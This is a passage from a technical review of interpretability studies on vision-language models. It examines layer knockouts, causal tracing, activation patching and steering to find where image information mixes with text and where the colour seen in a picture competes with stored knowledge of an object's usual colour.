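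The same experiment shows how much the scoring can matter. When the model could choose only among "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", the inserted vectors recovered the right answer in every case of localisation with shapes. Without that restriction, its most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and a score based on the probability of the right answer was 0.08 out of 1. Even with the original image and no intervention, "center" was the most likely word in 184 cases, so the model's 100% baseline on this task also depends on the restricted choice.

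### Where image and text begin to mix

Palacios and colleagues compared models to find the layers at which text starts to use the image. They ran knockouts and layer skips on six benchmarks, with 2,000 examples from each. They applied each test to a block of layers that grew upwards from the input, and separately to a sliding window of five layers. They scaled the scores so that the intact model scored 1 and the model with no image at any layer scored 0.

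Skipping the first six layers left the average score above 0.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B, while skipping about half the network reduced it to chance. The most damaging five-layer windows were around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA (25% of the way up), layer 12 in InternVL2, and layer 16 of 36 in OneVision (44% of the way up).

In LLaVA, the knockout and the skip lowered the score at about the same depths, which suggests that the model processes the image and mixes it with the text at the same time. In OneVision, the knockout took effect in later layers than the skip. Blocking text from attending to the image in layers 6 to 12 hardly affected the score, but skipping the image tokens' processing in those layers lowered it greatly. Palacios and colleagues conclude that these layers process the image alone, before the model begins mixing it with the text.

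The reason for the difference is unclear because the two models differ in almost every component. LLaVA-1.5 has a frozen CLIP encoder and a Vicuna backbone, and its training used 558,000 image-text pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. OneVision has a different encoder and a Qwen3 backbone, and its training updated all of its parameters on 85 million pairs and then 22 million instruction examples. Any of these differences could have produced a separate stage for images.

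These results also seem to conflict with the large early drop that Zhang and colleagues found, since LLaVA lost little performance when its first six layers received no image information. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability, mainly in the 13-billion-parameter model, whereas Palacios and colleagues measured benchmark performance in the smaller model. Blocking image information in the first layers may make the model less confident but still leave later layers enough of it to get the answer right. The early stage would then exist but be mostly unnecessary for a correct answer.

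Skipping layers hurts performance much more for text tokens than for image tokens. On text-only benchmarks, skipping a few early layers reduced performance almost to chance. One explanation is that early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, which image tokens do not need. This fits the finding by Krojer and colleagues that image tokens already resemble the text vectors of later layers when they enter the backbone.

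### Tracing influence inside the vision encoder

All the experiments so far intervene on the backbone or its input. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) intervened earlier, in the vision encoder, and asked whether the most influential image tokens are the ones covering the relevant object. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

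Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. The clean run gives a score for the original picture. The corrupted run gives a lower score for the same picture with noise added. The third run uses the noisy picture but restores one token at one layer to its value from the clean run. The token's influence is the share of the lost score that this recovers:

Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

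For example, if the three scores were 0.30 for the clean picture, 0.10 for the noisy one and 0.20 after restoring the token, Γ would be 0.5.

Kumar S and colleagues then measured how much each token's patch overlapped a box drawn around the object. Over 100 examples, the correlation between influence and overlap was only 0.062. It rose slightly in CLIP's later layers but stayed weak. In one example, a token with an influence of 0.718 had an overlap of 0.049, and several other influential tokens had no overlap at all. Average correlations in six larger vision-language models were similarly low, between about −0.02 and 0.09.

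The overlap measure may exaggerate the mismatch. Kumar S and colleagues divide the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. If the box covers 20 patches, a patch entirely inside it scores 1/20, or 0.05. The token with an overlap of 0.049 could therefore be on the object. The share of each patch that falls inside the box would be a better measure. The tokens with zero overlap are stronger evidence of a mismatch, since they are entirely outside the box.

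Patches exchange information in the encoder, so a token outside the box may still carry information about the object. Its influence therefore does not show that the model ignored the object. The amount of influence also depended on the kind of corruption. For LLaVA-1.5, the most influential token averaged 0.95 with one kind of noise and 0.64 with blur. Kumar S and colleagues call the evidence from the larger models preliminary, and they have only one run for SmolVLM, one of those models.

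An ablation by Neo and colleagues suggests instead that information about an object sits in the image tokens on and next to it. They replaced these tokens, about 33 on average, with an average token before the input reached the backbone. LLaVA-1.5 then stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it. The figure was only 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens, and 5% when they replaced the few background tokens whose vectors are unusually large. Some researchers think those background tokens hold information about the whole image.

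These findings can both be true. Neo and colleagues removed a whole group of tokens at once, whereas Kumar S and colleagues restored one at a time, and restoring one token may add little when many of its neighbours carry similar information. Neo and colleagues also chose simple photographs in which the model could no longer identify the object once noise covered it. That excludes pictures where the model could identify the object from its surroundings, which is where we would most expect tokens outside the object to be influential.

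### Errors in blocking experiments

Blocking too narrow a window of layers can hide an important route. If heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 all copy the colour to the word "banana", blocking layer 10 alone may change very little. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on one type of question. The drops grew as the windows widened, and the two stages gradually merged into one, so the number of stages observed depends partly on the window's width. When Neo and colleagues blocked the object's patches and their neighbours, no single window reduced performance by more than 18%, but blocking all layers reduced it by 33%.

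Information can also get round a block through positions that the experimenter left open. Salazar and colleagues did not block the tags that a chat model adds around the question. This may be why blocking the route from the question to the last position lowered performance by only 1.5 points on natural relations, a task that clearly relies on the question tokens. The information could have passed through the tags, or the model could have switched to the direct route. Salazar and colleagues leave this to future work. Blocking both routes and the tags together would help to decide between the two explanations.

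A small drop is ambiguous if the model was hardly using the image, so comparing each drop with the no-image score makes it easier to interpret. On relations between shapes, LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.5% with the image and 24.8% without it. Blocking the route from image to question lowered the score by 3.7 points, which was everything the image had contributed. For Qwen3-VL on natural relations, the drop of 34.9 points was about 59% of the image's contribution.

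Conversely, a large drop does not always mean that the blocked route carried the answer. A knockout does more than remove information, because softmax redistributes the blocked weight over the remaining positions. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the image and 40% to the text. After the block, the text gets all of it, so the head adds 2.5 times as much text content as before, which may disrupt later layers. In the experiments by Palacios and colleagues, some interventions took the score below zero, meaning that the model did worse than it would have with no image. Missing image information cannot explain the part of the drop that falls below zero.

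This problem may also affect Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attention and the MLPs. They set the output of one or the other to zero at the question positions for nine layers, then checked which words the logit lens returned at the last layer. When they started at the first layer, removing the MLPs reduced the overlap with the original words by about 90%, and removing attention reduced it by about 60%. They conclude that the MLPs do more to build meaning. But text processing is so fragile in the early layers that the figures may mostly reflect how badly each removal disrupts later processing.

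LLaVA-1.5's recognition of shapes is the hardest result to interpret. When Salazar and colleagues swapped vectors between pictures, recognition appeared to use the direct route, as it did in Qwen3-VL. Yet blocking the direct route lowered LLaVA's score by only half a point, while blocking the question tokens from the image lowered it by 75.5 points, to exactly its no-image score. The last position may be unable to find the shape until the question tokens have received some information from the picture. Alternatively, blocking the question tokens may have disrupted the model so much that it could no longer use the direct route, even though that route was still open. Blocking the question from an equal number of irrelevant background patches would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone.

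## Swapping activations to find where sight and stored knowledge compete

Blocking a route can disrupt a model as well as deprive it of information, so a large drop in performance is hard to interpret. Activation patching disrupts the model less. It replaces an activation with the one that the same model computed at the same place for a different input, so later layers receive something close to what they normally receive. Suppose the inputs are a photograph of a yellow banana and a copy in which the banana is blue. If the swap changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow", the swapped activations must have carried information about the colour. Salazar and colleagues used such swaps to learn which route a model takes. Three studies from 2026 use them to find where the colour in the picture competes with stored knowledge of the object's usual colour, and two of these seem to disagree about which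 positions matter.

### One swap, step by step

Every swap has a source run, which supplies the activation, a target run, which receives it, and a site, the layer and position at which the experimenter makes the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that looks like this for the two bananas:

1. Run the model on the yellow banana (the source) and save its activations.
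2. Run it on the blue banana (the target) with the same question, and overwrite the activation at the chosen site with the saved one.
3. Compare the new answer with the answers from the two undisturbed runs.
4. Repeat at other sites.

The site can be as large as the residual stream at every position of a layer, or as small as one attention head's output at one position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large sites and then narrowing the search.

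To score a swap, let Δ be the score of "yellow" minus the score of "blue" at the last position. The restoration score, as Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, define it, works like the influence measure in causal tracing and gives the share of the gap between the two runs that the swap closes:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Suppose Δ is −4 in the target run, where "blue" leads, and +6 in the source run. If the swap brings Δ to +1, then R = (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the swap left Δ unchanged, and a score of 1 means it brought Δ to the source run's value.

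The flip rate is the share of cases in which the swap changes the model's top answer. In the example, "yellow" now leads by 1, so the answer flips. Another pair of photographs might start at −8, have a source value of +2 and move to −3. R is again 0.5, but "blue" still leads, so the answer doesn't flip. Flip rates therefore depend partly on how narrow the original lead was. Some papers count any change of answer as a flip, while others count only a change to the competing colour.

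In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the way of corrupting the input, and found that these choices could change which parts of a model appeared important.

### Choosing the pair of inputs

Swapping activations can only show where a model handles what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while using activations from the same sentence in Italian shows where it handles the language.

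Most of this work on colour uses Visual-Counterfact, an image set that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors* to make pictures conflict with stored knowledge. They collected objects with a well-known colour and found a photograph of each on a white background. They had LLaVA-Next generate likely colours for each object, then picked a new colour from the five least likely common ones. They changed the hue inside the object's outline but kept its texture and shading. The set has 575 colour pairs and another 877 pairs that reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry.

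Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models two questions about each recoloured object. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models gave the colour in the picture 82 to 84% of the time. When asked "What color are most strawberries?", they gave the usual colour only 38 to 47% of the time, compared with 84 to 87% when the photograph showed an ordinary strawberry. On these images, the models wrongly relied on the picture more often than they wrongly relied on stored knowledge, such as by answering "yellow" for a blue banana.

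The dataset allows two kinds of comparison. Changing the photograph while keeping the question finds sites that carry the colour. Keeping the photograph of the blue banana while changing "this" to "most" in the question finds sites that carry the choice between the picture and stored knowledge. Once that choice has produced an answer, the same sites may carry both the colour and the choice.

### Sufficiency and necessity

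If swapping the activation at one site turns "blue" into "yellow", that site is sufficient to change the answer, given everything else in the target run. The site might not be necessary, though, and experimenters usually test that by removing its output, which is called ablation.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose heads A and B both copy the banana's colour to the last position, and either copy is enough. Removing A changes nothing, because B still copies the colour. If the model instead needs both copies, removing A changes the answer, but inserting A's output into another run changes nothing on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as OR and AND arrangements and note that real networks can contain both.

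Ablation also has problems. Setting a head's output to zero is a convenient way to remove it, but zero is not a special value for the model and may put it in an unusual state. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the head's average output a slightly more principled replacement. They also note that in language models, backup heads sometimes take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they are.

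### When the picture overtakes stored knowledge

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model calls a blue banana yellow, it has encoded the blue but answers from stored knowledge. They tested ten models on 493 recoloured objects.

They first applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer and compared the score of the colour in the picture with that of the object's usual colour. For each colour, they took the highest score among six spellings, such as "blue" and "Blue". The crossover is the first layer where the picture's colour takes a stable lead. On average, it came 36% of the way up the layers in DeepSeek-Janus, 42% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 71% in Qwen2-VL-7B, with the other models in between.

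An early crossover did not guarantee a reliable answer. In LLaVA-OneVision, the crossover came at 60% depth, and the picture's colour led at the final layer for 96% of images. In InternVL2-8B, the crossover came at 66% depth, and the picture's colour led for only 58%.

The InternVL2 figure probably overstates how often the model fails. In a later experiment on 293 of these images, the same model answered 83.6% correctly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that in InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the picture's colour ranked between about 69th and 559th among possible next words, so the models were probably about to begin their answers with something other than a colour. The lens is then comparing two unlikely first words, and the higher-ranked one may not be the colour that the model eventually gives.

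Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states to test whether the picture's colour was present when a model failed. Even at 10% depth, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.86 in all seven of the smaller models, and their confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to answer with the picture's colour or the usual colour. However, the probes appear to separate recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, since the paper lists probes for specific attributes as a further test. They could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the editing, without telling blue from green.

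The paper also reports that success depends on the final lead of the picture's colour over the usual colour (correlation 0.847 across seven models). This is almost true by definition, because the success rate is the share of images for which that lead is positive. The more informative result is that encoding strength hardly predicted success on individual images (AUROC 0.528).

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the content survives. They trained a decoder on ordinary photographs alone to redraw a picture from the image tokens at the backbone's final layer. They then gave the backbone pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, a test on which all three of their models scored near zero. People shown the redrawn animals counted the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of cases. On smaller sets of recoloured objects, 94 to 98% of the reconstructions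 kept the new colour.

This is an unusually clear case of information that can be read from a layer where the model cannot use it. The model takes its answer from the last position in the final layer, and no later layer can carry information from the image tokens to that position, so the image tokens at the final layer cannot affect the first word of the answer. The information could still have been usable at an earlier layer.

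### What a whole-sequence swap can show

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues next tried to show that the crossover layers cause the answer. They ran nine of the models on the blue banana and, at one layer, replaced the residual stream at every position with that from the yellow-banana run. Across 100 images per model, 60 to 84% of the answers changed from the picture's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last position changed 0 to 1%. They conclude that the crossover layers drive the decision, and that swapping only the last position, a standard method for language models, fails in vision-language models.

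In a set of illustrated cases, the swaps took place at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 in InternVL2 and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL, just below the models' average crossovers of 13.5, 21.2 and 19.8. The paper does not give exact layers for its main results.

Swapping the whole sequence should have the same effect at any layer. Layer 13, for example, receives only the residual streams from layer 12. If all of them come from the yellow-banana run, layer 13 and every layer above it compute exactly what they did in that run, so the model must begin its answer as it did for the yellow banana. Swapping everything at the input amounts to showing the model the other photograph.

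The argument holds only for the first word of the answer, because later words can attend to what the lower layers computed from the blue banana. It also fails in DeepStack-style models if the swap takes place below a layer that receives new image features, but none of the nine models is of that kind.

The results seem to fit the argument. When a model had originally answered with the picture's colour, the swap changed its answer to the object's usual colour in 79 to 94% of cases. This is close to the 82 to 87% accuracy that Golovanevsky and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs in three of the same models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also treat the absence of any flip towards the picture's colour as evidence of a one-way effect, but such a flip would require the model to answer "yellow" for the blue banana and "blue" for the yellow one.

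Swaps of part of the sequence can still localise something. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the image tokens alone, and then the text tokens alone:

| Model | Crossover depth | Flips, all tokens | Flips, image tokens only | Flips, text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78% | 77% | 1% |
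| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82% | 57% | 0% |

In most of the models, the image tokens still determined the colour given in the answer at the layer of the swap. The information the text tokens had picked up by then was not enough to change it. This agrees with the direct route from the image to the last position that Salazar and colleagues found for recognition.

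In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, replacing only the image tokens was less effective than replacing all tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this gap to architecture and note that it disappears in the larger models. The layer at which the swaps were made could also explain it. These two models have the latest crossovers in the table, so the swaps were probably made in later layers, after some of the colour information had already moved to the text tokens. Repeating the comparison at every layer would distinguish the two explanations and show where the transfer happens.

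### Keeping the picture and changing the question

Lietzow and colleagues kept the blue banana in both runs and changed the question, using "What color is this banana here?" in one and "What color is a banana usually?" in the other. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of PaliGemma 2 and one LLaVA-NeXT model, and swapped activations only at the last position.

The analysis used only objects for which the model answered both questions correctly. This left between 73 and 212 of 467 objects per model, because the models often gave the picture's colour when asked for the object's usual colour. The results therefore describe how a model ignores the picture when it succeeds, which the smaller Qwen model did for only about one object in six.

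Swapping the residual stream in either direction had little effect in the lower layers and a growing effect in the higher layers. R has to reach 1 at the final layer because the model takes its answer from that one vector, so the informative result is where R rises. Lietzow and colleagues define a decision window as the shortest run of layers that accounts for 80% of the rise. This window covered 7 to 16 layers and began between 52% and 76% of the way up the model.

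Swaps towards the picture's colour took effect at earlier layers than swaps towards the usual colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inserting the vector from the "this" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers to the picture's colour by layer 18, while the reverse swap took until layer 21 to flip half of the answers to the usual colour. In LLaVA-NeXT, the two layers were 12 and 31. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that answering from the picture is the default and that answering from knowledge requires further computation.

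They then swapped the outputs of individual heads. They averaged each head's two restoration scores and picked out the heads whose result lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. These made up 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the upper half of the network. Some were suppressing heads, which pushed the answer away from the source run's answer. The other 8 to 24 per model were promoting heads, which pushed towards it.

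When Lietzow and colleagues set the promoting heads to zero at the last position, 68 to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question changed to the picture's colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers to the "this" question changed. Removing the suppressing heads flipped 0.5 to 19.2% of the knowledge answers. The effect was concentrated in a few heads in some models and spread across many in others. One head in PaliGemma 2 3B flipped 58.7% of the knowledge answers, while no head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped more than 9.4%.

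Some of the gap between knowledge and visual answers may arise because the knowledge answers had smaller leads before ablation. These models mostly give the picture's colour even in response to the "usually" question, so when the usual colour does win, it may win only narrowly. An ablation that shifted both kinds of answer by the same amount would then flip more of the knowledge answers. Reporting the average change in Δ for each question would help rule this out.

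The way in which Lietzow and colleagues selected the heads matters too. They found them by changing the question, which favours heads that respond to the instruction. In a second experiment, they kept the question fixed, swapped activations between the ordinary and the recoloured photograph, and selected heads again. About 61% of the newly selected heads had also appeared in the first selection, but ablating the promoting ones had very different effects:

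| Model | Heads found by changing the question: knowledge / visual answers flipped | Heads found by changing the photograph: knowledge / visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

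In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the second set of heads mattered more for visual answers than for knowledge answers. Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that none of the visual flip rates comes near 68%, which suggests that visual answers are harder to break. But visual answers also depend on particular heads. They may be harder to break because more heads carry the colour and any one of them can be enough, rather than because visual answers need no active mechanism.

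The heads found by changing the question are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on pictures that defy expectations in other ways, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads. Ablating the promoting heads selected on these pictures flipped 38 to 59% of the knowledge answers and 4 to 14% of the visual ones. The samples were small (17 to 33 pictures per model), and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

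### Routing heads and writing heads

The important heads seem to do two jobs. A routing head affects which information reaches the last position, while a writing head adds a vector that directly raises the score of one of the colours.

To look for routing, Lietzow and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went to the image under the two questions. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads' attention to the image was on average 19 to 24 percentage points higher when the question was about "this" banana. In PaliGemma 2, it was about the same under both questions, although removing the heads still changed the answers. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that these heads read different content from the same places, which an attention map would not show.

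To look for writing, they applied the logit lens to the difference between a head's outputs under the two questions:

z = W_U W_O (h_this − h_usually)

The matrix W_O maps the head's output to what it adds to the residual stream, and W_U is the model's output matrix. The picture's colour was among the top 20 words in more than 80% of cases for a few late-layer heads, but almost never for most of the other selected heads. Those other heads must affect the answer through later layers, but they may not all do so by routing information. Some may add a signal that later MLPs use to retrieve the usual colour.

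Removing selected MLP sublayers flipped 11 to 74% of the knowledge answers and at most 1.4% of the visual ones. The effect was strongest in the smaller Qwen model. Finding the heads that select regions of the image requires different comparisons from finding those that determine whether the answer follows the image or stored knowledge.

### Reconciling the results at the last position

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that swapping the last position does almost nothing, while Lietzow and colleagues built a whole account on swaps there. The experiments differ in what changed between the runs, which positions the researchers swapped and at which layers:

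| Study | What differs | Positions swapped | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | photograph | all | one, just below the crossover | 60–84% flip |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | photograph | last | the same | 0–1% flip |
| Lietzow and colleagues | question | last | every layer | window begins at 52–76% depth |
| Lietzow and colleagues | photograph | last | every layer | window begins in the same range |

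The last row helps most in reconciling them, because it shows that swapping the last position does change the model's preference if the swap comes late enough, even when only the photograph changes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose a layer just before the picture's colour became the leading answer at that position, which in LLaVA-1.5 was layer 12 of 32, or 38% of the way up. If little information about the colour has reached that position by then, the swap changes little, and later heads can still copy "blue" from the untouched image tokens. The null result doesn't show that the method fails in vision-language models.

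Depth explains the results less fully for InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, where the swaps were made at 59% and 64% depth. These layers may lie near the start of the window, where the effect is still too small to flip an answer. Swapping the last position's activations at every layer in the same models would settle this.

The effect of a swap also depends on which two runs are compared. At layer 12 of LLaVA-NeXT, swapping the last position's activation between the two questions flips half of the "usually" answers to the picture's colour. At the same layer of LLaVA-1.5, swapping it between the two photographs flips at most 1%. This is probably because the last position holds the instruction before it holds the colour. When Lietzow and colleagues insert the "this" vector, both runs have the blue banana in their image tokens, so the swap may only need to make the later layers use the picture.

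A further swap could test this by taking the last position's vector from a run that asks what colour "this" red car is and inserting it into the run that asks what colour a banana usually is, with the blue banana still in view. The answer "blue" would mean the vector carried an instruction to report the colour in the image, while "red" would mean it carried the colour itself. We expect "blue" at lower layers and "red" near the top.

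### Steering between the picture and stored knowledge

A steering experiment by Golovanevsky and colleagues provides some evidence for this interpretation. They showed the model recoloured objects, recorded the last position under the "this" and "most" questions, and averaged the differences:

s = mean(h_this − h_most)

The average covers many objects and colours, so it should contain little about any particular colour. They added s at the last position in a few neighbouring layers to steer towards the picture, and subtracted it to steer towards stored knowledge. They tested it on questions that the model had originally got wrong. The table gives the flip rates for colour, with the most effective layers in brackets:

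| Model | Towards the picture | Towards stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% (16–19) | 57.2% (11–18) |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% (18–21) | 56.8% (17–22) |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% (17–20) | 46.3% (16–19) |

One vector could turn the answer into "blue" for one object and "orange" for another, so it must have changed which source the model used, while the later layers still had to supply the colour. For size, the rates were 67 to 86% towards the picture and 28 to 52% towards stored knowledge. This asymmetry fits Lietzow and colleagues' claim that knowledge answers need extra machinery. However, Golovanevsky and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of objects to compute the vector, so the rates could be lower on new objects.

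Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered with a different vector and gained much less. They subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary photographs from the average for recoloured ones, and added the result at every position. They also tried a version with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, so that they could strengthen some features and weaken others. The best results for each model were:

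| Model | Accuracy before | Adding the average difference | Adjusting separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 87.4% (layer 12) | 88.1% (layer 4) |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 87.0% (layer 3) | 87.4% (layer 3) |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 91.8% (layer 6) | 90.4% (layer 3) |

The largest gain, 3.8 points for InternVL2, came from 14 corrected answers and 3 new errors among 293 images. It was the best result across five layers and several steering strengths, so some of the gain may be luck. In InternVL2, adding the average difference raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, and almost nothing at layers 19 and 26. The paper places the crossover at layer 26 and 66% depth, but layer 26 of 32 is at 81% depth, and the average crossover it reports is layer 21.2. Either way, steering worked poorly around the layer where the picture's colour takes the lead.

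Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that adding their vector at the last position alone had no effect, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues steered there successfully. Golovanevsky's vector comes from a change of instruction, which the last position can pass on to later layers. Nooralahzadeh's comes from a change of photograph and encodes, at most, that an object has an unusual colour. In Nooralahzadeh's test, the question already asked for the colour in the picture and the models got most answers right, so even a vector that meant "use the picture" would have had less to correct.

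### One control for both directions

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can answer from the image or from its stored knowledge, as instructed. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples that cover colour, size, number, weight, and unusual places or times, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. Each question is asked twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model scores only if it ranks the right answer higher both times. A model that always answers from the image therefore scores zero, and guessing would score 25%.

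Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families averaged 14.7%, satisfying both instructions too rarely for patching to be useful. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on 1,136 examples about places and times before patching. The average rose to 52.7%, with large gains on colour but small ones on number and weight.

They then swapped the attention output at the last position between the two instructions. In each model, the swaps that changed the decision fell within a band of middle to upper layers. The widest band ran from layer 10 to layer 21. The researchers patched fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning may have created or strengthened part of this mechanism.

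The steering results partly address that concern, because Li and colleagues applied what they found to the original models. They learned a single direction u, of length 1, along which the two instructions differ. To steer, they replaced the activation's component along u with a fixed value c and left the rest alone:

h′ = h − u(uᵀh) + c u

One value of c steers the model towards the picture and another towards stored knowledge. With no instruction in the prompt, this steering raised the average score of the original models from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%, so the gain depends on the learned direction. When Li and colleagues required the model to write the exact answer, steering raised the score only from 8.2% to 17.9%. A model can thus rank the right colour higher without producing it.

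They also replaced each picture with a sentence that stated the same unusual fact, such as that an iceberg surrounds the Eiffel Tower. The original models then scored 43.4%. Almost all of the difference between sentences and pictures came from cases where the models were told to use the evidence. They did so 73.9% of the time with sentences but only 45.7% with pictures. When told to ignore the evidence, they succeeded about equally often, 69.5% of the time with sentences and 68.9% with pictures.

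The comparison favours text because the sentence contains the answer, whereas with a picture the model has to count legs or judge a tilted balance. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text score as an upper bound. The gap varied by task. The original models scored 32.8% with pictures and 49.1% with sentences on colour, and 2.8% with pictures and 60.4% with sentences on counting.

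## Finding the attention heads that link words to image regions

Swapping activations layer by layer narrows the search to a band of layers, but even five layers of Qwen3-VL-8B contain 160 attention heads. Researchers therefore repeat the swaps one head at a time. Lietzow and colleagues used this method to find heads that favour stored knowledge, and others have used it to find heads that connect a word in the question to a region of the image.

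### Searching 1,152 heads

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, searched all 1,152 heads in the 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Each search had four steps:

1. On 200 pairs of runs, patch one head at a time and measure how much this raises the score of the answer that the patch should produce, relative to the model's original answer.
2. On 100 other pairs, patch the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together. Keep the smallest set that produces the expected answer in at least 80% of cases, or the best set if none does.
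3. Test that set once on 500 further pairs.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Using separate pairs guards against heads that look important only by chance, and patching heads in groups detects information that several of them carry. The random heads come from the same layers because disturbing some layers does more damage than disturbing others.

### A task that shows what a patch carried

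Each picture was a strip of four panels, and each panel contained a shape with a letter inside it. The question was "What is the letter inside the star?", and the reply began with "Answer:", so the next token had to be the letter. The two positions that matter most are the shape token ("star") and the colon, which is the last position. Here is an invented pair of the kind they used:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
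|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture, question about the star | star, T | heart, P | circle, K | square, R |
| Source picture, question about the heart | circle, M | square, F | heart, D | star, G |

Without a patch, the target run should answer T and the source run D. After a patch from the source to the target, the new answer shows what the patch carried:

- T means that it carried nothing that affected the answer.
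- D means that it carried the source's finished answer.
- K means that it carried a location. The source's answer is in panel 3, and the model has read the target's letter there.
- P means that it carried the request for a heart, which the model has then found in the target picture.
- R means that it carried the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4.

Gandikota and colleagues call the location a pointer. They first patched the whole residual stream at the colon, the last position, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the answer stayed at T in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29 it changed to K, most often at layer 24 (78.6%), and from layer 30 it was D in at least 95% of cases. The last position therefore holds the answer's location in earlier layers than the answer itself.

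### From the word to the panel

To find where the pointer comes from, Gandikota and colleagues patched the heads' outputs at the shape token. The search selected 16 heads, which they call binding heads, in layers 15 to 21. Patching all 16 changed the answer to K in 85.9% of held-out cases, while patching random heads did so in at most 0.1%.

Patching the queries and keys separately showed how these heads find the panel. Patching the source's queries into eight heads changed the answer to P in 81.0% of cases, so the queries carry the requested shape. Patching the source's image keys into eight heads instead changed the answer to R in 83.1% of cases, so the keys carry which shape is in which panel. Patching both moved the pointer in 95.0% of cases. When the source's image values were patched into the binding heads, the answer stayed at T in 95.4% of cases, although all the letters in the source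 picture were different. These heads therefore encode the star's location, while the letter inside it stays in the image tokens for later heads to read.

The pointer then has to get from the shape token to the colon. Another search found 16 relay heads for this step, 11 of them in layers 19 to 23. Patching the values that these heads read at the colon changed the answer to K in 87.5% of cases. When their attention to the text was blocked, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for random heads. In a stricter test, the researchers patched the binding heads in one run, then let only the relay heads in an unedited run read the shape token from the patched run. The answer was K in 89.0% of cases, so the relay heads are enough to carry the pointer.

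A search by layer alone would have underestimated the shape token's role. Patching the token's entire residual stream at a single layer moved the pointer in at most 36.1% of cases, at layer 20, while patching the 16 binding heads moved it in 85.9%. This is probably because the relay heads start reading the pointer at layer 19, before the binding heads finish writing it at layer 21, so no single layer holds a complete pointer that the relay heads haven't already started to read.

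### From the panel to the answer

The third search covered the queries at the colon and selected 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34. Replacing these heads' queries with the source's changed the answer to K in 74.0% of cases, while doing the same to random heads never did. When the researchers patched the binding heads but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the answer stayed at T in 98.4% of cases, so the pointer affects the answer through the gaze heads.

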